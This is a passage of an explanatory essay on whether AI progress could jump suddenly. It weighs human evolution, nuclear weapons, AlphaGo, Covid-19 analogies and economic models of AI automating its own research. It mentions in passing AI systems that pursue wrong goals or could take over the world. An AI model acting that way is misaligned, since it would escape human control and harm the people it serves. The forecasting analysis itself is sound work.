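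Ngo also breaks Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives 50% to the first, that simple changes would have made chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* considers the first claim almost certainly true, since humans did evolve from similar animals, which would raise the chance to about 30%. The commenter also doubts that the second claim bears much on the speed of takeoff, because researchers in other fields have overlooked big ideas too, and important measures still seldom jumped when somebody found those ideas.

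Ngo replies that AI differs from other technologies because people do not design its details. They choose a training task, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until it performs well. Researchers who understand the result poorly can easily miss an important improvement, as many did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. They may also train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, so a major ability could appear as a by-product, as it did in evolution. An idea discovered late may also cause a bigger jump, because more computing power is available to use it. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

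Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how much of the human advantage comes from brain size. Christiano thinks most of it is size, plus small adjustments of the kind primates were already undergoing. He extended the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans to estimate that a chimp would be four standard deviations below the human average, an IQ of about 40. Yudkowsky doubted the comparison because people with such scores have often suffered damage and are not simply scaled-down humans. He also pointed out that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. Christiano answered that elephants need most of that brain to run a large body.

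If Christiano is right about size, a missing ingredient is less necessary, but one might then expect extra hardware to produce a sudden gain. AI Impacts considers this unlikely because, if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it before they reached human level. A jump would require some reason why they couldn't have done this earlier.

Christiano also set a limit on how much the human case can raise a forecaster's probability of a jump. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster would have given Christiano's explanation before considering the human case. If the explanation is true, humans would have risen abruptly even in a world where AI progress is continuous. The abrupt rise therefore had a probability of at least *p* in such a world and at most 1 in a world where AI will jump, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/*p*. If *p* is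 50%, the evidence can at most double the odds of a jump, which would raise a probability of 10% to 18%.

Yudkowsky objected that specific theories that explain away awkward facts often deserve a low prior. If *p* is only 10%, the odds could increase tenfold, and the same starting probability of 10% could rise to 53%. But Christiano's explanation is not far-fetched, because neglected measures of other technologies have often jumped, so a ratio of two or less is easier to defend than one of ten.

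### Two kinds of nuclear threshold

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace warns against confusing two kinds of abrupt change associated with nuclear weapons. One occurs in a single pile of uranium, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about 1/22,000 of its original size after ten thousand rounds. If the average is 1.001, only 0.2% higher, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds.

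Yudkowsky uses these figures to argue that AI could go just as suddenly from mediocre to excellent at improving itself. Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison confusing, because AI has no obvious equivalent of lost neutrons. Any AI that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold in some sense. How sudden the jump is then depends on how long each improvement takes, which is something to estimate with models of AI research.

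The other abrupt jump was in explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, measured in energy per unit of weight. The estimate stays above 3,000 years if one assumes a straight-line trend or leaves out early gunpowder.

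Grace argues that the critical threshold in a nuclear pile explains very little of the jump in explosive power. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, so even if they had made steadily stronger bombs from then until 1945, each year would have brought around a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The larger cause, which Grace describes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), is the gap in energy per kilogram between chemical and nuclear sources. The richest chemical fuel on Grace's list, compressed hydrogen, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram, the poorest nuclear source holds more than 580,000, and nothing on the list falls between them. Even a bad nuclear bomb should therefore be far more powerful than a chemical one.

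Grace also guessed that feeble nuclear bombs were impossible, because too little material would not explode at all. A reader disagreed, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with a yield of about ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the important question is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945. If it was nearly as hard to build as a strong one, nobody had a reason to build it first.

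In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano also treats the bomb as the best example of a discontinuity, but he thinks physics gave good reason to expect one. Energy comes in a few kinds with very different densities, so a general expectation of gradual progress doesn't support a strong prediction there. Grace sees no obvious parallel in AI. To use the bomb as a guide, a forecaster would have to identify two kinds of AI with a huge gap between them and nothing to fill it. The comparison again depends on a missing ingredient, so it adds little evidence that AI has one.

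### Payoff thresholds and spending in advance

The bomb does illustrate another argument, about payoff thresholds, where a small technical improvement brings a large gain in value. For example, as boats gradually improve, they eventually become able to reach the next island. Similarly, AI's technical skills might improve smoothly while its economic value, or its ability to take over the world, jumps.

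AI Impacts replies that investors tend to smooth out the jumps that people care about most. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires them at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires them at just under 500. Buyers would pay a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so manufacturers would develop it while it still cost almost a hundred times as much to make. Value for money would therefore hardly change when bullet speed jumped.

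The atomic bomb seems to fit this pattern, since its jump in energy per unit of weight brought no clear gain in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, explosive energy equal to a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate at 1920 prices. The same energy from a 1946 atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development.

But the comparison is rough, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive while the nuclear ones cover the whole bomb, and AI Impacts had too few early prices to establish a trend. Energy per dollar also leaves out the cost of delivery. Grace notes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015) that an atomic bomb needs one aeroplane, whereas the equivalent in small bombs needs many aeroplanes and crews. Christiano, whose estimate includes more of these costs, reckons that the atomic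 bombs built during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, even with development included, and that atomic bombs were ten times cheaper by 1950. That is very fast progress, but it took several years.

Grace doubts that early investment smoothed out a jump in the bomb's value for money. A few years earlier, most physicists did not believe such a weapon was possible, so nobody had been weighing the investment and waiting for costs to fall. Once the American government took the idea seriously, it spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on it within a few years. Grace says the bomb might have been much cheaper if the government had not paid for speed. It enriched uranium by several methods at once, for instance, which accounted for about half the project's cost. In that case, wartime haste, rather than investors' foresight, would explain why the bomb's value for money was ordinary.

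Spending in advance can smooth a jump only if people know what to spend on. AI companies already know that human-level AI would be valuable and can pay for expensive early versions of it, but they cannot pay to develop an idea that nobody has had yet.

AGI might face a payoff threshold of its own. In a world run by humans, an AI that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better might suddenly become far more valuable. AI Impacts considers this argument weak, because people differ widely in skill and an AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

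The value of the bomb also depended on how many a country had. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would let one country dominate the others. Several commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* replied that the United States had such a lead from 1945 to 1949 and could not have used it to dominate. It had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948, and slow bombers to carry them. One commenter added that software is different because it is trivial to copy once written.

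Copying can amplify a jump in quality that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. One argument for expecting a jump in AI is that the first AGI could be copied into millions of AGIs almost at once. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied this way. A better audio player can spread to every computer, but the player it replaces was only slightly worse. The same reply applies to the argument that a developer with enough computing power to find and train an AGI will have enough to run a vast number of them.

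### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is the most relevant of the three cases because it is an AI system. It beat Fan Hui, a professional Go player, in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Yudkowsky stresses that it broke the trend in playing strength even though most of its components already existed. He doesn't recall experts in the field announcing a year earlier that AI was about to beat professionals. He sees AlphaGo as an example of what happens when one team combines the right ideas before anyone else.

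Christiano estimated how many years ahead of the trend AlphaGo was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, a margin at which the stronger player wins about three games in four. By DeepMind's figures, the strongest later version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which puts AlphaGo 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware, and noted that ratings based on a program's games against other versions of itself tend to exaggerate improvement. He first estimated five or six years, then settled on about ten.

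A lead of ten years would just meet AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity, but only if it came from a single advance. DeepMind produced several versions over about two years. Christiano estimates that the version that beat Fan Hui was four or five years' progress ahead of the programs of four years earlier, which is close to the old trend. Most of the lead came afterwards, as DeepMind kept improving the system. Progress in Go may therefore have been a very rapid acceleration or several smaller jumps, depending on how finely one divides DeepMind's work.

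Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to neglect. Small teams and single programmers had written the earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory put far more money and engineers into the problem. This matches the neglected measures in AI Impacts' count, but Christiano did not expect AGI to be neglected. In 2021 he thought investment in AI would reach trillions of dollars before AI became extremely powerful. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

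Yudkowsky replied that a well-funded field can still neglect the approach that matters. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on better software in general, but no other team of that size, with comparable hardware, was building a similar system. Likewise, the Wright brothers' work was a small part of all work on transport, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of all military research. He thinks AGI might come from the most crowded line of research, but that we shouldn't assume it will. Christiano answers that such inventions usually start out weak, and that by the time they have a large effect on the world, many people are working on them and progress has become more regular.

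The faster progress of 2026 does little to settle this part of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both of their accounts are compatible with an acceleration. In Christiano's account, heavy investment speeds up progress and also removes the neglected opportunities that cause jumps. In Yudkowsky's, trends can be smooth and steep until someone finds the decisive approach.

The two sides also read the same trend line differently. In comments that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the writer Gwern points out that the previous method in Go, which chose moves by simulating many possible continuations, had stalled. On its own, it still could not match human champions in 2021. Progress continued only because someone found a new method. On this view, a smooth line through the old and new results hides that dependence. This is a good reason not to assume that trends must continue, but a new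 method that keeps progress on its trend is not a discontinuity.

AI Impacts considered a different claim, that DeepMind's AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system, but did not investigate whether anyone had been trying hard to improve that ability. It said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI had produced even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had been working on. Go strength comes close to meeting that condition, since small teams had worked on it for years, but their effort was tiny compared with what companies now put into general AI.

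### How far one example can move a forecast

People remember these cases because they are striking, which limits their value as evidence. With hundreds of technologies to choose from, someone looking for a dramatic jump would almost certainly find one whether or not AI is prone to jumps, so the existence of an example has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The bomb is also one of the ten events in AI Impacts' count, so a forecaster who starts from that base rate and then raises it because of the bomb counts it twice.

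AlphaGo has a similar selection problem. Christiano contrasted it with translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, where he saw a long slog without big jumps. Selection is less of a problem for human evolution because it is the only known case of human-level intelligence arising, but that also means nobody can tell whether it was typical.

An example can show that a mechanism is possible. How much this matters to a forecast depends on how likely AI is to share the mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers apart from the first, that a jump in some measure of AI has a 1% chance over ten years at the average rate for past trends, but a 30% chance if AI has a missing ingredient. A forecaster who gives the missing ingredient a 10% chance should put the probability of a jump at 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 4%. One who gives it a 50% chance should put it at nearly 16%. Moving from 4%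 to 16% requires evidence about AI itself, which a second historical example would not supply.

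## What the Covid-19 pandemic is taken to show

The Covid-19 pandemic is also a single historical case, but almost everyone in the AI debate lived through it. Some writers use it to argue that people misjudge exponential growth, and others that governments ignore warnings. It also shows how researchers can estimate the probability of a rare disaster when they have records of earlier ones.

### Growth that looks negligible at first

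Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days. After fifteen days there are 3,200 cases, which a large country might hardly notice. After thirty days there are 102,400, and half of them appeared in the last three days.

This outbreak contains no discontinuity, because every count is exactly where a doubling trend predicts. But a straight line fitted to the first three days rises by about 33 cases a day, and at that rate the cases added between day 3 and day 30 would have taken more than eight years to appear. An observer who used that line and checked only on those two days would record a discontinuity of eight years because they had chosen the wrong curve.

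Experiments from March 2020 suggest that many people do guess close to the straight line. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) questioned 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in scientific or technical subjects, while the country's schools and non-essential shops were closed. In their scenario, 974 cases grow by 26% a day and reach about a million in 30 days. Students who were told the daily rate and had no calculator gave a median guess of 15,000. The median was 256,000 among students who were told instead that cases double every three days, which is the same growth.

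The students did much better when the question was about time. When they were asked how long the outbreak would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which was correct. Someone forecasting AI may therefore do better to ask when a system will reach a stated level than how capable systems will be in five years. But the students knew the growth rate, which an AI forecaster has to estimate.

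Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found the same bias in estimates of the real outbreak. They asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In another experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated what it would be in about two weeks. Those who worked towards the answer in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the estimates of those who guessed it directly.

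King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Microbial Primer* that exponential growth is not always fast. They imagine a drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. The pool is about 1.5% full after five minutes and overflows after six. If the number of drops doubled once a year instead, the pool would take 36 years to fill.

An epidemic can also accelerate without a jump. King and colleagues compare two strains of a virus. On average, a carrier of the slower strain infects 1.1 other people and a carrier of the faster strain infects 1.2. Starting from one case, the slower strain causes about 117 new infections in the fiftieth round of transmission and the faster one about 9,100. When the faster strain takes over, total cases grow more quickly, although no single day is far above the trend. The faster AI progress of 2026 is a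 change of this kind unless someone can identify a single advance that was far ahead of the trend.

Public surprise at a new AI system is therefore weak evidence of a discontinuity, because smooth exponential growth surprises people too. Suppose the public would be astonished 90% of the time after a discontinuity and 70% of the time after rapid but continuous growth (these numbers are invented). Astonishment would then raise an initial 10% estimate of the probability of a discontinuity to only 12.5%.

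### Comparisons of 2026 with February 2020

The best-known comparison between AI and the early pandemic comes from Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he recalls that only a few people were talking about the virus in February 2020, and that the whole world then changed in about three weeks. He thinks AI is now at the stage where warnings seem overblown, but that it will be much bigger than Covid. His main evidence is his own work. He tells the AI what app he wants, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to finished software. A couple of months earlier, he had to guide and correct the AI.

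Shumer describes a continuous change, although the comparison with the pandemic suggests a sudden break. He writes that it was "not like a light switch" but like noticing that rising water has reached your chest. He also writes that new techniques in 2025 made progress much faster. Elsewhere he calls the latest models "a different thing entirely" from incremental improvements, but gives no measurement that would distinguish a jump from a faster trend.

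John Coogan, who hosts a technology talk show, objects to the comparison in *AI Is Not Covid*. He points out that Covid cases followed a logistic curve, which starts out nearly exponential and flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially and has plenty of room left, but expects its effects on society to come as a series of logistic curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. His point about flattening concerns how far growth can go. The limit for Covid was at most the world's population, while the limit for AI is unknown. Neither an exponential nor a logistic curve contains a jump.

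Coogan also argues that anyone could catch Covid at any time, while AI will affect some jobs long before others. Patients, for instance, still want a human surgeon to operate on them. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas the spread of AI depends on markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy in three weeks, but weaker reasons to doubt a sudden jump in capabilities, because a laboratory could make a sudden gain that its customers take years to adopt.

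In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing…*, the policy analysts Chilson and Frazier (2026) argue instead that any comparison with a disease that killed millions will frighten people, push legislators towards restrictions and distract from what AI lets ordinary people do. That may be a reason to choose another comparison, but it isn't evidence about how likely a jump is.

### Whether institutions act on warnings

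Shumer's comparison implies that people will ignore the signs until it is too late. AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna had considered that possibility in the first months of the pandemic, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She starts from Christiano's economic definition of a slow takeoff. Such a takeoff should give people time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. She argues that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

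Governments had dealt with SARS, but they did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Similarly, methods that work on weaker AI systems might fail on more general ones. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. Although experts had warned of such an outbreak for years, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March 2020, and anyone who wanted early action risked looking panicky. Krakovna concludes that, unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

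This argument changes how much the probability of a discontinuity matters, but not the probability itself. Developers who expect gradual progress might postpone safeguards because they count on having time to react. If institutions would waste that time, even a forecaster who thinks a jump very unlikely has reason to want the safeguards early.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI systems would gradually become more capable all over the world. He also expected the direct effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars, while it took months of careful data analysis to show that Covid was worse than seasonal flu. Another commenter replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had already given the world plenty of practice and warning.

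Krakovna conceded that she was unsure how well the pandemic matched a slow takeoff. Her first draft had compared it to a "medium" takeoff lasting months. She now thought that the response during 2020 was most relevant to a medium takeoff, and the general lack of preparation before 2020 to a slow one. She doubted that visible economic effects would persuade everyone. She expected that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would take the risks of more powerful AI more seriously, but others would point out that their own robot was not trying to take over the world.

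Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought a slow takeoff would be easier to handle than Covid. He estimated that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but he expected institutions to have several years to make decisions about AI. In 60 days, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a millionfold, while a measure of AI that doubles once a year grows by 12%. His argument therefore depends on takeoff being slow. He also warned that without an obvious crisis, institutions might never start making decisions quickly.

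Shah's second argument was that Covid created unfamiliar problems, such as supply chain shortages, while the underlying reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals should stay much the same as the systems improve. When another commenter pressed him, he agreed that governments had also failed at familiar problems, so novelty could not excuse their response. His third argument was that AI safety researchers hope to learn from failures in weak systems and prevent failures in powerful ones. The equivalent for Covid would be what governments did about pandemics before Covid appeared, judged by what they knew at the time.

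In a later review, Krakovna still endorsed the comparison but saw some reason for hope. Although Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant, partly to avoid cancelling Christmas, governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus. This suggests that institutions can get better at handling warnings they have seen before, but a discontinuity would not give them that practice.

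### The fire alarm argument

Krakovna expects people to disagree about the importance of general AI until it arrives. Yudkowsky made a stronger version of this claim in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

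Yudkowsky infers that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that nothing short of AGI itself will let people respond to AI without that fear.

People can always dispute what an AI achievement means. Yudkowsky thinks that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that chess does not require general techniques. AlphaGo impressed him more because its methods were more general. But he says we would need statistics from a thousand Earths to know whether a victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

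His other reason is that even inventors can fail to see their own success coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "decades" when flight was decades away. If experts would say "decades" whether success was near or far, the likelihood ratio of their saying it is close to 1.

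Events since 2017 fit part of his prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed all of them, and none produced general agreement that AGI was near.

But the lack of an alarm is weak evidence about whether a discontinuity is coming. Yudkowsky gives considerable weight to a scenario in which outsiders see almost nothing until an event equivalent to Hiroshima, which would look to them like a jump. Krakovna expects the same lack of agreement during a slow takeoff.

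Grace (2021) doubts that people are waiting for an alarm or need one. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while a real fire alarm was ringing. She thinks concern usually grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. Her examples include the hole in the ozone layer, early experiments with recombinant DNA, and Covid. Concern about Covid came in waves, and people never came close to agreeing on how careful to be, but many took precautions anyway.

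The pandemic thus supports both Grace's claim that people can act without an alarm and Krakovna's claim that they act late. Delay does more harm when the danger grows faster, and after a sudden enough jump in AI capabilities, the gradual process Grace describes would have no time to work.

### Estimating the chance of a pandemic

Researchers who study epidemics have past cases to count. For *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled records going back to 1600. They based their main analysis on 395 epidemics up to 1945, because vaccines and treatments ended many later ones. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population, and fitted a curve for how often epidemics reach each intensity. At the severe end of this curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

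The number of epidemics also varies from year to year. If a share *p* of epidemics reach a given intensity, and *n* epidemics occur in a year, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The researchers averaged this chance over twenty-year periods. On their curve, about 0.35% of epidemics are as intense as the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, so the chance of such an event is about 0.35% in a year with one epidemic and just over 1% in a year with three. If epidemics occur at the same rate as between 2000 and 2019, the researchers expect one that intense about every 400 years.

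An epidemic that kills people at the rate Covid did, about 2.5 million a year, should occur about every 59 years. That is a chance of 1.7% a year, or 16% over a decade. The researchers left Covid out of the data they used for the curve, so the estimate does not depend on the pandemic having happened. A forecaster could have seen from such records that a pandemic was fairly likely within a few decades, but not that one would begin around the end of 2019.

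Even with hundreds of past cases, the estimate depends on how the forecaster defines the event. When Marani and colleagues assume that Covid would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, the estimated interval between pandemics of that severity rises from 59 to 209 years. That still implies a 38% chance of such a pandemic in a lifetime of 100 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which the researchers consider possible in the coming decades, the chance would rise to 76%.

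Once an outbreak has begun, epidemiologists can also estimate its basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R₀ is above 1, the outbreak tends to grow. Early estimates can be too high because a few people who infect many others may account for a large share of the first cases. Small errors also compound. If the outbreak of 100 cases doubled every four days instead of every three, it would reach about 18,000 cases in thirty days instead of 102,400. But epidemiologists can soon detect such an error from new case counts, and they can use the theory to estimate roughly when growth will end. In simple models, an outbreak with an R₀ of 2 starts to shrink once half the population is immune.

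AI forecasters have no record of earlier transitions from which to estimate a yearly rate. They can't use the pandemic figure of 1.7% a year, because it depends on how often new diseases emerge and how deadly they are. The closest counterpart to R₀ is the returns to research, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers disagree about its value.

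## Models of AI speeding up its own development

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the argument relies on this step repeating, with the first machine designing the second, the second designing the third, and so on.

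I. J. Good did not consider how much harder each improvement might be than the last. If the third machine is ten times as hard to design as the second, and the second is only twice as good a designer as the first, progress slows even though machines do all the work. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that fully automating AI research is enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

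### When progress feeds on itself

Most of the models concern a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Whether one occurs depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the previous one, and twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each doubling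 in months if the first takes a year.

| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

With an *r* of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The curve may still describe progress well until software nears some limit, as an exponential curve describes the early part of an epidemic.

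Economists express the same idea as an equation in which efficiency *A* grows at the rate δ*R*^λ*A*^(1 − β). *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher the faster ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). That rate increases as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Returns to research equal λ/β, so this is the same condition as an *r* above 1. (The table assumes that λ is 1.)

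Progress could come in a burst even if *r* is low. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If a company suddenly had a hundred times the research effort assumed in the table, every entry would be divided by 100. Even with an *r* of 0.5, the first six doublings would then take less than eight months combined, although the seventh alone would take nearly eight. How abrupt the burst is depends on how quickly AI takes over the research, and *r* determines whether progress then keeps accelerating.

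### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers in the field had grown. If software efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, for example, *r* is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. They found that software had probably improved faster, which implies an *r* above 1. If *r* is above 1, the first AI systems able to do all AI development could produce far better ones within months on the same hardware.

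*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates. Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. Other researchers' central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and its range of 1.07 to 3.21 is entirely above 1. The ranges for chess and vision include values above and below 1.

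All of these estimates come from a period when people did the research and their computing power grew quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the growth in computing power, which would stop in a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson examine two obstacles to AI speeding up its own development. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They expect both obstacles to slow progress, but argue that experiments and training runs could keep getting faster on the same chips, because better algorithms have made them more efficient in the past. They conclude that plausible workarounds exist, which doesn't mean the workarounds would be enough.

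Training time limits progress even if *r* is high. If each generation takes at least a month to produce, developers can produce at most twelve a year, and progress cannot become infinite on any date, however large each improvement is. Forethought therefore expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can no longer shorten the training cycle. Capabilities could still increase greatly if developers had first shortened the cycle from months to days.

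### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, objects that the standard model assumes more researchers can make up for less able ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

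Tadepalli instead divides AI research into a large number of tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on them per unit of computing power. Human researchers can do every task, but their number is fixed, and so is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. The tasks are complements, so abundant work on some only partly makes up for too little work on others.

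If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the tasks left to people limit how fast the whole project can go. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well one task can replace another, an AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output at most 5.9-fold, even with unlimited computing power. One that can do 90% of them could raise it about 370-fold.

If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. If that computing power supplies as much research labour as the human staff, total output can't exceed twice what the staff would produce alone, even when AI can do nearly every task.

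A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles. Whether progress eventually accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

To calculate efficiency returns, Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient. Half the weight went to an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, inferred from the falling cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The other three estimates shared the remaining weight equally. In two of them, the computing power needed to train a language model or an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every eight or nine months. The third, which covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale,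 is just 9% a year. The pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency returns are the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability was harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Using METR's timings of people doing 96 tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still requires people. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power, which gave capability returns of 3.45.

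The 60% figure depends on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the figure to about 30%. With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns then fall to about 1.4, still above 1.

The main estimates of both returns thus satisfy the condition, but the efficiency estimate barely does. In this calibration, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

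| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (a software intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49% figure, because it doesn't depend on whether either number is just above or just below 1.

Tadepalli also calculated how much each input adds to the uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. A forecaster who learned the efficiency rate would, on average, be about as uncertain as someone who is 84% sure of the answer. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest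 fifth.

The four published estimates vary enough to allow such differences. Used alone, the estimate from the science test would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the one that excludes scale-dependent improvements would give 0.10. Another weakness is that the growth rates cover different periods. The science-test estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the figure for research staff starts in late 2022.

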